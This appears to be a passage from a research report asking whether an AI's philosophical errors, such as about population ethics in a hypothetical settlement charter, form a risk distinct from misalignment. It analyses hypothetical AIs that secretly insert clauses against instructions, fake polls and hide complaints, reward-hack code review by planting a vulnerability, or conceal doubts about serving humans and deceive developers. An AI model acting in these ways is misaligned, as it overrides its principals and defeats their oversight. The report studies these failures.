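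Christiano and Shah treated philosophical error as clearly separate from alignment and gave it a lower priority. Dai thought it was urgent and wanted the word "alignment" to cover it so that alignment researchers would not ignore it. But a researcher can accept that philosophical error is a different problem from misalignment without accepting any particular view of how much it matters.

Christiano has kept the two apart since. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he restated his definition and then described other, "non-alignment" risks of the transition to advanced AI. The one that scared him most was that humanity's thinking about what it wants could go wrong. If a world with AI and a world without it arrived at different views of what is good, he would not know which to trust. People whose thinking had gone wrong would by then be happy with the result, and nobody outside the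 system could tell them to try again. He thought this made the danger similar to misalignment in an important way, since humanity does not get many attempts at either.

### A careless question to an oracle

Dai also questioned whether motive and competence can be separated at all. He imagined an AI that perfectly imitates a human who wants to help the operator. This seems to solve the problem of motivation, but the imitation is no more competent than the human, so its designers connect it to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. Some questions are unsafe because the oracle would start optimising for something harmful while looking for an answer. The imitation is not very careful, so it eventually asks one of these questions, and the oracle destroys the world.

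Shah called this a failure of competence. The imitation did not foresee that its question would destroy the world, and would say it did not want that. Dai replied that it was also a failure of motivation, because once the oracle begins its harmful search, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what the operator wants. He also argued that if safety researchers worked out in advance which questions were safe to ask, it would be very strange to say they had contributed nothing to aligning the system.

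Shah then said he had been thinking only about the imitation. He would not apply the distinction to the combined system, because it contains several agents and has no single motivation, though if pressed, he would say that its motivation had failed. This surprised Dai, because one of Christiano's proposals, in which a human answers questions with the help of many simulated copies, also involves several agents. Christiano was willing to describe groups as trying to do things. He said that the oracle is not aligned when someone asks it a question that sets off harmful optimisation, and that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such a question. A system whose parts work at cross purposes may not be trying to do any one thing.

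Dai pointed out that if a system can be aligned in one situation and not in another, alignment is a property of the system and its situation together, so it is unclear when we can call the AI itself aligned. Shah ended up roughly agreeing with Christiano and withdrew his general statement about systems of several agents.

When the imitation asks its question, its motive is good but its judgement is bad, so the failure in that component at that moment is one of competence alone. For the system over time, the two kinds of failure cannot be separated, because a failure of competence in one component produces a failure of motive in the whole. Which kind of failure destroyed the world therefore depends on the component and moment one considers.

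This is less of a problem for philosophical error than it may appear. The oracle case is hard to classify because something in it eventually works against the operator, which never happens in the first three versions of the charter example. In those versions, the adviser is trying to serve the officials when it drafts the charter, when they sign it and for as long as the settlements last, so its motives are the same whenever we assess them. But a philosophical error could also lead to a case like the oracle. If an adviser trained its successor on its own mistaken theory of what people want, the successor might not be trying to do what anyone wanted, and it would again be hard to say whether the failure was philosophical error or misalignment.

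### The charter under each definition

The table classifies the four versions of the charter example under three of the definitions. Except where noted, the officials end up with the worse charter. In the first column, "wants" has its everyday sense.

| Version | Trying to do what the officials want | Trying to serve their true goals | Producing good outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The adviser settles the question without noticing it | Aligned | Aligned, but mistaken about what those goals require | Not aligned |
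| 2. The officials choose wrongly after a fair briefing | Aligned | Aligned, unless the adviser could see that they were acting against their own goals and kept quiet | The outcome is bad, though the AI may not have caused it |
| 3. The adviser sincerely persuades the officials of a mistaken view | Aligned | Aligned, but mistaken | Not aligned |
| 4. The adviser acts against instructions it considers immoral | Misaligned | Aligned, if it acts for the sake of what the officials really value | Aligned if its moral view is right and its clause improves the charter, otherwise not |

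Version two may not involve an AI error at all. If human civil servants had prepared the same briefing, the officials would still have spent an afternoon on its arguments and quite possibly made the same choice. The mistake is the officials', and the AI has done what any honest adviser would do. Christiano said much the same about the corruption of values in general, which he thought "isn't really a problem about AI at all" but one of many problems that AI affects.

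One reason not to dismiss version two so quickly is that the briefing may have been less fair than it looked. Christiano observed that, in ordinary English, a helper makes a mistake if they fail to notice or mention a consideration that would completely change what the other person wants. If the adviser left out such a consideration because it did not see its importance, the case becomes a less obvious form of version one.

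The other reason is that AI may be why the officials had to choose so soon. Dai worried that AI could give people power faster than their moral development could keep up. If AI designed the ships that made settlement possible a century early, it made a human error much more dangerous, even though it did not make the error itself. Speaking to Filan, Christiano compared this to asking whether nuclear war is a risk of the industrial revolution. He thought it would be reasonable to count it that way, and that many future dangers would then count as AI risks. But this way of counting classifies risks by what changed the circumstances in which people make errors, rather than by who made the error.

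Version four is clearer, because it is misalignment at least on the narrow definition. The moral reasoning is only the cause, as a badly chosen reward might be in another system. The system is misaligned even if the charter that the officials asked for really was immoral, in which case the adviser made no philosophical error.

Under the broad definition, an adviser that deceived its government would count as aligned if the hidden clause made the future better. Officials who discovered the clause could not tell whether they had been lucky, because an adviser with a terrible moral theory would have behaved the same way and been just as confident. This is a good reason to keep a word that refers only to what an AI is trying to do, however broadly "alignment" is defined.

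### Where published taxonomies put it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes four areas of risk from highly capable AI.

- Misuse occurs when a user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment occurs when an AI "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
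- Mistakes are cases in which an AI produces "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm" without knowing that they would.
- Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

Only in version four does the adviser know that it is doing harm, but the other three versions could also count as misalignment, because Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a very broad sense. They define an AI as misaligned if what it does is harmful for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would reject. These are reasons that the AI could in principle predict, so they must be present somewhere in the system or its training. An AI that tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral, with no way of knowing where they are, has only made a mistake. An AI that turns down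 loan applicants because it has absorbed a bias against a minority group is misaligned, whether or not it has any concept of what it is doing.

The adviser in version one resembles the loan system because its habit of following the majority came from its training and is somewhere inside it. Its designers would presumably not endorse "most treaties do it this way" as a reason for deciding how many people should ever live, even if the proportional rule is right. Version one is therefore probably a case of misalignment by this definition.

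Sincere moral beliefs can also count as misalignment. Shah and colleagues describe a share-trading AI whose developers reward it for making money and penalise it for insider trading only when they catch it. Such training might select for a system that "honestly believes" its fraud is legitimate, which Shah and colleagues classify as misalignment. The case resembles version three, in which the adviser honestly believes a mistaken theory of population ethics, but the trading system's developers already know that fraud is wrong and would reject the belief as soon as they found it. In version three, the adviser may have reasoned carefully from premises its designers find attractive, and they might read the whole argument and endorse every step.

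If they would, version three is not misalignment by the DeepMind definition. It doesn't easily fit the other areas either. Nobody intends any harm, so it isn't misuse. It is at most an odd sort of mistake, since the harm comes from a persuasive argument and a government decision, not directly from a short sequence of outputs. It isn't structural if a better argument from one adviser would have prevented it. The definition therefore covers crude philosophical errors but misses the sophisticated ones, which worried Dai most. Asking what the designers would endorse after ideal reflection, instead of what they would endorse now, could close the gap, but then nobody could apply the definition to the charter without first solving the problem in population ethics.

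Version two also falls between the categories. The officials do instruct the AI to do something harmful, but Shah and colleagues treat misuse as driven mainly by an adversarial user, and these officials mean well. Their scheme allows for such gaps, since they say that the four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and that they drew the lines to group risks that call for similar countermeasures. They exclude mistakes from their work because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Their example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line that needed maintenance. An engineer can inspect a transmission line, but there is no agreed way to check a theory of population ethics.

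Version four, by contrast, closely resembles one of the same paper's examples of misalignment, which appears under the heading "Paternalism". An AI helping to plan a city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. Believing that people would agree "if they knew better", it persuades the planners, invents polls that show public support and hides the complaints it receives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by a panel of international experts, uses a broader scheme that divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour, such as "giving misleading advice", and loss of control, in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI across society and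 the economy.

Version one would count as misleading advice. Version four is also a malfunction, though only a small step towards loss of control, since the adviser slips in one clause rather than taking over the government. The scheme covers version two only if the officials' haste came from relying on AI too much.

Version three fits best under the risk to human autonomy, one of the systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as partly having values that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or deception. The officials sincerely hold their new view, and nobody deceived them. Whether the view is their own depends on whether an argument too persuasive for them to evaluate counts as manipulation. Carlsmith thinks people have not yet worked out what manipulation means for highly capable AI.

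In one experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their texts and in their own views. In another, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Though these cases are more modest, they make it plausible that busy officials would sign a charter without questioning its assumptions. But the second experiment was possible only because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

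Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned general AI could cause a catastrophe, and that aligned general AI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They also think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. A third possibility is that well-meaning but mistaken officials rely on an obedient AI adviser. As with misuse, the AI's obedience allows the harm, but nobody has a harmful purpose, so defences designed to detect bad actors would find none.

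### Four tests of a distinct risk

A philosophical error will usually fit under some heading in these schemes if one stretches the heading. A better way to decide whether the risk is distinct is to ask what purpose a separate heading would serve. To deserve one, philosophical error should pass four tests.

1. It can occur alone. The error can do lasting damage even when no misalignment, misuse or other recognised failure is present.
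2. It has its own cause. Whatever produces the error is different from whatever produces the other failures, so that removing their causes would leave it in place.
3. It has its own means of detection. The checks that reveal misalignment or misuse would not reveal it.
4. It has its own remedy. Fixing it takes work that nobody would do for the sake of the other risks.

A risk that passed the first test but failed the rest would be separate in principle, but developers would have no practical reason to treat it separately, because their existing work would already address it. Later sections of this report discuss causes, detection and remedies. The definitions above are enough to apply the first test.

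Version three gives the clearest case, with a few changes to rule out other causes. Suppose there is one world government with no rivals and no deadline. Its officials are honest and spend a year on the decision instead of an afternoon. The adviser tells them everything it knows and tries to do what they would want on reflection. But it has made a subtle mistake in population ethics, and its arguments persuade them to adopt the wrong charter. On Christiano's definition, this error involves no misalignment, and neither misuse nor a race contributed to it.

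The damage also depends on the decision to make the charter permanent, but the damage from misalignment depends on other conditions too, since a misaligned AI is dangerous only when it is capable and has some power over the world. The test is whether the error can do damage without another *failure*, and a permanent rule against wars over land is not obviously a failure. If it is one, because no government should make such a rule before settling the moral questions, then the problem is at least partly one of governance.

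Christiano allows that an aligned AI can misjudge when to ask and what to say. The definition of alignment therefore does not guarantee that an adviser really trying to help would insist that the officials settle the question for themselves before matters got this far. Whether it would be likely to do so is a separate question.

Misalignment can also occur without philosophical error. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that programmers reward according to how many of its code changes they accept. It learns to get changes accepted instead of writing good code, and eventually plants a vulnerability that lets it bypass review. We can recognize this failure without a theory of value.

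The other versions do less well. Version one passes on Christiano's definition but probably fails on DeepMind's, which already counts an unexamined habit as misalignment. In version two, the error occurs without any misalignment, but it may not be an AI's error. Version four fails because the damage comes through an adviser that deceives its operators.

The broadest definition counts any AI whose use turns out badly as misaligned, so no version of the risk in which the AI causes the bad outcome could count as distinct from misalignment. A burned-out power line or a wrong medical diagnosis could not count as distinct either. Someone who uses "misalignment" this broadly can still ask whether philosophical error is a distinct part of the alignment problem, and would need the same four tests to answer.

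## Whether an aligned AI would leave the question to humans

An adviser that is really trying to help a government ought to notice when a question is not its to decide. If it told the officials that the charter depends on an unsolved problem in ethics and waited for their answer, it would not need to be good at ethics itself. On this view, alignment already deals with philosophical error, because an aligned AI would leave such questions to humans.

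### The case for deference

While discussing Christiano's definition of alignment, Shah argued that it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their values and take no irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. The AI would not have to know which values were right. Shah compared it to an employee, who usually has a sense of when to act on their own initiative and when to get a manager's approval. An AI should likewise be able to predict which actions people would find crazy, and ask before taking them.

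Carlsmith reaches a similar view by separating "rogue" behaviour from ordinary poor performance. It takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that it is bad for an AI to kill everyone, escape from its developers' control or lie about its motives. An AI that avoids such behaviour but is unsure about a philosophical question might well be able to "just ask us". He agrees that a good future probably depends on getting many of these questions right. But he doesn't think people have to answer them now, or even know how they eventually will, as long as they take the next few steps well.

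A philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety told Dai that developers should, and probably will, build corrigible assistants that have no philosophical views of their own to act on. If someone asked such an assistant about population ethics, it would set out the possible positions, explain why they cover all the options, and give the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend their lives working out a small part of this, and their successors can't fully trust even that part. The philosopher agreed that the problems were important, but thought they were so hard that it made sense to wait for such assistants.

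For deference to prevent a permanent mistake about the charter, five things have to be true.

1. The adviser recognises that it has reached a philosophical question.
2. It can ask the officials without distorting their answer.
3. The officials answer well, or their answers improve with time.
4. They have time to wait for a good answer.
5. Nobody does anything irreversible in the meantime.

Whether the officials have time depends more on their rivals, and on what agreements they can all keep, than on the AI adviser. The other four conditions depend at least partly on the adviser.

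### Noticing that there is a question

Shah's comparison with an employee works best for decisions that look unusual. An employee thinking of selling the office building will ask first. But people divide things by headcount all the time, so a proportional charter would not strike the adviser or the officials as crazy, even though its consequences in this case are extraordinary.

A long legal document contains many assumptions of this kind. If the charter contained a hundred, and the adviser had an independent 99 percent chance of noticing each one, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of noticing them all. Most of the ones it missed would do little harm. But an assumption that nearly everyone shares is especially easy to miss, and the officials would probably miss it too.

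This is not a strong objection for population ethics, because philosophers have written a great deal about it and a capable adviser would have read their work. It is stronger for questions nobody has thought of yet. Shah made a similar concession. An AI could learn from history that power corrupts, or that people resent those who exploit their weaknesses, and would then hesitate before doing anything like that. But the future may hold problems that nobody could infer from the past, and he said he did not know how to deal with those.

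Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, described a stranger way for deference to fail, in which a well-meaning AI comes to believe that it is living in a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence. In the simulated world, its user would approve some drastic and irreversible action that the real user never would. Shah objected that an AI that could predict its user's refusal and went ahead anyway would hardly count as aligned. Kosoy replied that this AI could not predict the refusal, because it believes it is in a world where the user says yes. Shah accepted that flawed reasoning could cause a catastrophe in this way, but saw no argument that it was likely, since the first very capable AIs might not think about simulations at all. The case is certainly far-fetched, but bad philosophy can give an AI false beliefs about what people would say, and an AI that acts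 on those beliefs can then go wrong.

### Asking without changing the answer

An adviser that recognises the question still has to decide how to put it to the officials. Carlsmith recalls an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about an AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible. Its search for easy paperclips will lead it to odd objects that people would not count as paperclips. If its designers tell it to ask us about each object and count only those where we say yes, the search will lead it to equally odd cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes". Carlsmith thinks the problem is real but more limited than this suggests, because a concept only has to withstand the pressure an AI puts on it. Staying within the bounds of honesty, for example, puts less pressure on the concept of honesty than trying to be as honest as possible.

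Dai's worry about asking humans applies even if the AI isn't looking for loopholes. Machine-learning systems can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs found or constructed to make a system go wrong. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust, and thought that even an aligned AI could trigger such failures by accident. It could put people in situations so new that their value judgments would be more or less random, or invent entertainments far more addictive than video games or social media.

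Even an attempt to find out what people want could turn into a search for adversarial examples. Suppose the officials ask the adviser which charter they would like best, and it tests thousands of descriptions on a detailed model of how they react. The description that scores best might be of a good charter, or of a mediocre one in words these officials can't resist. Dai calls such weaknesses "human safety problems" because they resemble the safety problems engineers study in machines.

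Christiano agreed that people behave badly, by their own standards, in some situations, but asked what the comparison with machine learning added. Dai said it had changed his view of how widespread the problem was. He had once thought of human failures as similar to software bugs that appear in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly in only a small range of possible situations, and badly in a great many others.

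Shah found the comparison weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgments to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but argued that people can also reason explicitly and tell when they are out of their depth, and that their reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one they evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other to some extent. But he argued that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe, or that one can overrule the other. He suggested that this safeguard had already failed against Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults, and doubted that it would hold against a much more powerful persuader. Shah agreed, on balance, that some wrong arguments are probably extremely persuasive.

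Dai's examples show that persuasion can overcome the safeguard in large numbers of people. They also show why outsiders matter, since people who had never accepted Nazism defeated it. If everyone accepted a bad argument about the charter, there would be no such outsiders.

Another participant thought that Dai trusted reflection too much, because moral reasoning can lead to almost any conclusion and instinct is the real safety check. On this view, someone whose grand theory requires killing a whole class of people should trust the gut feeling that this is wrong. That is good advice about mass murder, but instinct gives little guidance on whether a trillion modest lives are better than ten billion excellent ones.

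The assistant without philosophical views never argues for anything, but it would still need philosophical judgment to choose which arguments to present. Dai argued that the map of arguments grows exponentially, and that nobody knows how much of it one has to explore before a problem is solved. If every argument had three serious replies, the tenth round of replies alone would contain 59,049. The assistant would therefore have to leave out nearly everything, and even with no opinion on population ethics that it wanted to act on, it would need opinions about which objections are serious. A mistake about that could mislead the officials as badly as a persuasive speech. They could consult several assistants from different developers, but this would not reveal mistakes that all the assistants had learned from the same books.

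Asking also assumes that people can understand the options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers an AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants. He writes short fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants according to the ants' own concepts. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many of the ants. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but cannot use an antifungal treatment. In a later memoir, a council of humans has given up asking and judges what the ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

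The council is in effect doing the ants' philosophy for them, with no way to check whether it is right. An AI that could no longer explain its options to people would be in the same position. The charter is an easier case because the officials can understand both rules in an afternoon, even if they can't tell which is better. Conitzer himself suggests that people who propose aligning superintelligent AI may be imagining something less far above humans. Asking people might therefore work for the charter but fail for later decisions.

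One might answer that an AI clever enough to create these problems would also be clever enough to avoid them, and that if its users dislike having their values corrupted, an aligned AI will too, and will take precautions. Dai replied that many users won't have thought about the danger, and that under some designs their AIs would be no more concerned than they are. He wasn't confident about his own AI either, because it might face a choice that it couldn't make without him, but asking him might corrupt him.

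### AIs that serve someone else

The officials may also hear from AIs other than their adviser. Suppose a company would profit from the proportional charter and owns an equally capable AI that is perfectly aligned with it. The company could use that AI to change the officials' values.

Dai expected attack to be easier than defence in this kind of contest. An AI can easily learn to manipulate, because its trainers only have to check whether the target now believes or does what they wanted. Training an AI to protect people is much harder, because nobody can say in general what distinguishes manipulation from useful information or honest argument. The officials could refuse all outside contact, including with humans who might be repeating what an AI told them, but then they would also cut themselves off from anyone who could show them they were wrong.

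People with simple values have a further advantage. Someone who cares only about the glory of their god, and is sure of it, can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind, but people who are still unsure what to value can't do this because they need to hear new arguments.

Shah replied that this was mainly a problem of incentives, which policy might address, and that aligned AIs should be able to protect people against other AIs of similar ability unless defence is much harder than attack. He admitted he was confused about the subject. The company in this example is misusing its AI, so philosophical error is only part of the danger. But the officials' defence depends on a philosophical distinction that nobody can yet draw precisely. Even Dai said he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same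 to him. Another participant pointed out that what one ethical system regards as corruption, another regards as improvement.

Experiments on persuasion help with only the easy part of this problem. A researcher can count how many people change their minds about population ethics after talking to an AI, but no measurement would settle whether they did so for good reasons.

### Whether the officials would answer well

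Even if the adviser asks perfectly, the officials can still be wrong, as in the second version of the charter example. Dai later described an overseer and a corrigible AI as a single agent that pursues a distorted version of what the overseer really values. For instance, the overseer may give too much weight to a contemporary religion or ideology. A lack of interest in arguments against one's present beliefs is a worse distortion because it also keeps the others in place.

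Dale and Saad discuss a more general reason to doubt human answers. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection has shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines their justification. For example, if people feel that a larger population is better because ancestors who felt this way left more descendants, the feeling may be poor evidence about which charter is better. Dale and Saad argue that, on a wide range of approaches, solving the alignment problem requires carefully addressing these arguments, and that it isn't obvious what to align AI with instead of human preferences. The arguments give the officials a reason to distrust their own answer, but not much reason to trust the adviser's, since the adviser learned its ideas about value largely from humans.

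Shah's optimism rests on the hope that people will improve. At one extreme he described, the people who operate AI agree that they need to understand philosophical reasoning much better. Free from worry about food, shelter and disease, they deliberate for a long time and make progress, and their AIs help by raising arguments they had missed. At the other extreme, the operators see no need for such deliberation or help. Shah was very pessimistic about that case, because an AI that learns what its operators want will probably learn that they don't want help with philosophy. He could not see how to build an AI that would help them anyway.

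This concession is important because it means that whether deference works depends on the people the AI defers to. An AI that helps careful people to be careful would also carry out the careless decisions of others. Shah therefore regarded the problem as one of social coordination and supported more public writing about what humanity should do after it builds advanced AI.

Christiano suggested that an AI could be corrigible to an idealised version of people, such as the officials after long reflection in a safe environment, rather than to people as they are. Dai pointed out that even idealised humans might not be perfectly safe, but he was interested and asked whether Christiano's own approach to alignment could produce such an AI. Christiano said it could. A more basic difficulty is that nobody can ask the idealised officials anything. The adviser would have to predict their conclusion about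 population ethics, much as the council interprets the ants, so it would still be answering the question itself.

### Waiting, and what counts as irreversible

Shah wanted an AI to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until people understood their values. Dai asked how it could recognise such actions without already having values. Nearly every action has some irreversible consequence, so what matters is whether it destroys something important. He gave the example of a negative utilitarian, whose overriding moral aim is to reduce suffering. They might conclude that they should spend all their money on preventing space colonisation, because it could spread suffering on an immense scale. For them, spending the money on anything else would be an irreversible, high-impact mistake. Dai concluded that the rule would work only for someone who was already fairly sure of their values.

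Shah said he had meant something closer to continuing the status quo. In a separate discussion, he accepted that words like "dangerous" and "large" depend partly on human values, but thought that little followed from this, because any realistic AI will know a lot about human values, and even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already did.

Alex Turner, who was developing a method for limiting an AI's side effects, gave a more technical reply. In his method, the AI has a set of auxiliary goals, which need not resemble human values at all. Before it acts, it estimates how well it could achieve each goal after the action and how well it could achieve the same goal if it did nothing. It then pays a penalty for the differences. If *V* is the AI's ability to achieve goal *i*, the penalty is

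Σ |*V*ᵢ(action) − *V*ᵢ(nothing)|

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to fill space with people, to keep the population small and to leave most planets untouched. If nobody adopts a charter, the adviser could achieve each goal to a level of 60 out of 100. If the proportional charter takes effect, the levels become 90, 5 and 10, and the penalty is 30 + 55 + 50 = 135. Booking a meeting room might change one level by one point. In Turner's experiments, unpublished at the time, even random or simple goals led to the behaviour he wanted.

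This answers part of Dai's objection. An AI can recognise that a permanent charter is drastic without knowing whether it is good. But the method would not satisfy the negative utilitarian. It compares every action with doing nothing, so it does not penalise the AI for losses that come from leaving things as they are. Turner accepted that there would be some such losses but considered them largely negligible. A negative utilitarian would disagree because they hold different values.

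Another difficulty arises if the adviser only drafts the charter and the officials sign it. The penalty will not discourage the adviser from writing a terrible charter unless it covers what the officials do with the draft. But a penalty that covers this will discourage all influential advice, including a warning not to sign.

Dai compared a human overseer to a badly designed AI, with tangled code and many security holes, that had passed tests only in a narrow range of conditions. A much more powerful AI could not safely ask such an overseer about anything it liked. It would have to find smaller questions that the person could handle and work out the larger answer from them. Shah replied that people could gradually widen the range of things an AI does. At first they would be very cautious and would deliberate at length before allowing anything with a large impact. The officials might, for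 example, adopt a charter for one planet and let it expire after twenty years.

In the comments on Dai's 2019 post, Shah also argued that overseers who care about philosophy will probably think about value corruption, since several people already do, and that a corrigible AI would then take care not to corrupt their values. Dai answered that people may want to be cautious but not know how, and that the AI's questions might themselves be corrupting. He saw no good solution within this approach that didn't require solving hard philosophical problems. Shah then suggested that the AI could hold back potentially corrupting questions while helping people develop a theory of value corruption.

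Shah's gradual approach seems the best reply to Dai on this point. It replaces one permanent decision with many temporary ones, and a bad temporary charter is not a catastrophe. It is less useful for learning the answer. After twenty years the officials would know whether the settlers had fought over water, but they would not have learned from the trial whether more people with modest lives were better than fewer with excellent ones.

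### Why manipulation cannot wait

Carlsmith is happy to postpone some philosophical questions, including policy on space colonisation, until people have AIs they can trust with these questions. He makes an exception for manipulation because most of the advanced AIs people work with may be able to manipulate them, even when they are doing alignment research or looking for alternatives such as whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). People therefore need these AIs not to manipulate them in disastrous ways before they can rely on the AIs' help with anything else.

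An AI also cannot settle what manipulation is just by asking people, because the way it asks might manipulate them. Suppose the adviser can predict that 70 percent of the officials will choose the proportional rule if its briefing begins with the danger of war, but only 30 percent if it begins with the danger of overcrowding. Both briefings contain the same true statements. The adviser has to choose how to begin, knowing the likely effect. It could choose at random, but then chance would decide the charter. Telling the officials about the effect seems better, but the adviser could also predict how each way of telling them would influence their choice.

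Carlsmith thinks even minimal safety requires superintelligent AIs to extend ordinary ideas about fair persuasion in ways people would endorse, including to cases people cannot understand. He thinks an AI's concepts can differ somewhat from human ones. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and an AI with a somewhat alien idea of honesty might be too. But the match has to be closer in borderline cases, and a very capable persuader could meet those constantly.

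Developers could leave a margin for error by forbidding some kinds of influence besides manipulation. They might require all advisers to present moral arguments in a fixed format, or limit how long an official can discuss a decision with an AI. Such rules would make the AI less useful, and somebody would still have to choose the format.

If an AI knowingly manipulates its operators against their wishes, it is misaligned. But an AI could sincerely try not to manipulate anyone and be wrong about what manipulation is. This is the hardest case for the deference argument, because deference only works if the AI can ask humans a fair question, and this AI has made a philosophical mistake about what makes a question fair.

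### What survives perfect obedience

If the adviser follows every instruction exactly, the charter can go wrong in fewer ways. The adviser will not add the secret clause that it adds in version four. The officials can prevent the open persuasion of version three by ordering the adviser to keep its opinions to itself.

The officials still decide hastily in version two, but the AI is carrying out a human error, one they could have made just as easily with a briefing from civil servants.

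The unexamined assumption in version one is different because it is the AI's own error, and perfect obedience would not prevent it. No instruction can settle every detail of a long document, so even an obedient adviser has to fill the gaps, and it can fill them badly. It can make the same kind of error in choosing what to leave out of a briefing and how to word the rest.

An adviser aligned in Christiano's sense may do better here than an obedient one. Officials who have never heard of population ethics won't order their adviser to warn them about it, so an obedient adviser might say nothing. An adviser trying to do what the officials would want on reflection would have a reason to speak up, though it could still fail to see the problem or wrongly decide that they would rather not hear about it.

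The risk therefore remains even if AI obeys perfectly, but much of the remaining risk comes from human error. Shah said that the same problems would arise from a technology that made people more intelligent, which he took as a weak reason to expect solutions to come from outside AI research. Dai replied that more intelligent people would probably make faster progress in both philosophy and technology, whereas AI might speed up technology much more than philosophy. If Dai is right, even perfectly obedient AI makes human errors more dangerous.

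### Whether a good philosopher would obey

The deference argument also assumes that an AI can be both willing to defer and good enough at philosophy to recognise when it should. In his December 2025 post on alignment and philosophical competence, Dai argued that these qualities may conflict. Nobody has established what values are or whether some are objectively correct, so a philosophically competent AI should be uncertain about both. Some theories it cannot rule out, including moral realism, imply that serving humans could be wrong. If an agent's real values are the ones it would endorse after ideal reflection, the AI's may differ from any human's. An AI that takes these theories seriously therefore cannot be certain that it ought to be aligned.

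Dai thinks that a competent human with this much moral uncertainty should acquire generally useful resources, avoid possible moral catastrophes and wait until someone solves moral philosophy. A competent AI would seemingly have reason to do the same for itself, instead of serving humans unconditionally. The argument holds only if an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives, which Dai expects to remain true for the foreseeable future.

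Dai also described how training might hide the conflict. An AI under strong pressure to be aligned could become a confident anti-realist, since that position fits best with being sure that serving humans isn't wrong. Or it could profess uncertainty about values in general but never doubt its own. Either way, it would be obedient but worse at philosophy. Alternatively, it could conclude that it should not be so certain about serving humans and deceive its developers by hiding that conclusion. Dai had only recently thought of the argument and was unsure how much weight to give it.

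One commenter suggested that the argument depends on treating an AI as a single agent with its own point of view. Developers might instead build one system that does philosophical research without a sense of itself as an agent, and others that use the results on behalf of people and institutions. Ordinary tools would follow instructions and would not need to be good at philosophy. The commenter was not sure this would remove the conflict, which might return in the systems that use the research because they would have to understand it well enough to apply it.

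Dai's step from uncertainty to independence is also open to question. An AI that is unsure what is right should also be unsure about its own judgment, particularly if it knows that its training may have damaged that judgment in ways it can't detect. Leaving decisions to humans would then be a reasonable way to avoid causing a disaster. Alignment in Christiano's sense doesn't require certainty either. An AI can try to do what its operator wants without being sure that it should, just as people can keep a promise while doubting that they should have made it.

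This reply works best while the AI has good reason to doubt itself. An adviser that can't tell which charter is better has little reason to overrule the officials. But if it became convinced, after years of successful work in ethics, that the proportional charter was a terrible mistake, its doubts about its own judgment would no longer give it much reason to defer.

The assistant without views of its own might avoid this, since it can state an argument without acting on it, just as a historian can explain a religion without joining it. But the officials also need to know which arguments are good, and an assistant that could tell them would come close to holding a view. It could use the same skill to judge whether it should obey the officials.

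## Whether philosophical skill comes with general capability

An adviser that could reliably tell good moral arguments from merely persuasive ones would be unlikely to divide space by headcount without noticing the problem, or to talk the officials into a mistaken theory. Some writers expect AI systems to acquire this ability without special effort, because philosophy uses the same reasoning as other subjects. If they are right, philosophical error is mainly a danger from weak systems and should decrease as AI improves.

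### Why a better reasoner might be a better philosopher

The simplest argument that philosophical skill comes with general capability is true by definition. An AI that is better than humans at everything is better at philosophy, since philosophy is one of the things humans do. Carlsmith calls this the traditional answer in AI alignment and broadly accepts it. He expects a superintelligence to know much better than people themselves how they would extend their ethics to an unfamiliar case.

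But to ruin the charter, an AI only has to be good enough at law, engineering and explanation for the officials to rely on its draft, not better than humans at everything. So the argument needs the further premise that AI systems will become good philosophers before, or not long after, they become able to cause permanent damage.

One reason to think philosophical skill comes with general capability is that philosophy may be hard to separate from other difficult research. According to AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, the same core mental processes underlie philosophy and "non-paradigmatic" research, which is research without an established framework. On this view, an AI that could found a new science would already be doing much of what philosophers do. Williamson similarly claims that the methods of philosophy largely overlap with those of other sciences.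 Carlsmith also thinks much of philosophy is plausibly an extension of clear conceptual reasoning, together with logic, attention to evidence and habits that have worked elsewhere, such as preferring simple theories.

Dai is less sure that general ability is enough. He observed in an online exchange that people who work in cryptography have to be intelligent and careful, but most are not particularly good philosophers. He suspected that philosophy also takes good philosophical intuitions, though he had little idea what those consist of. The cryptography example is weak evidence, since most cryptographers have probably never tried hard to do philosophy.

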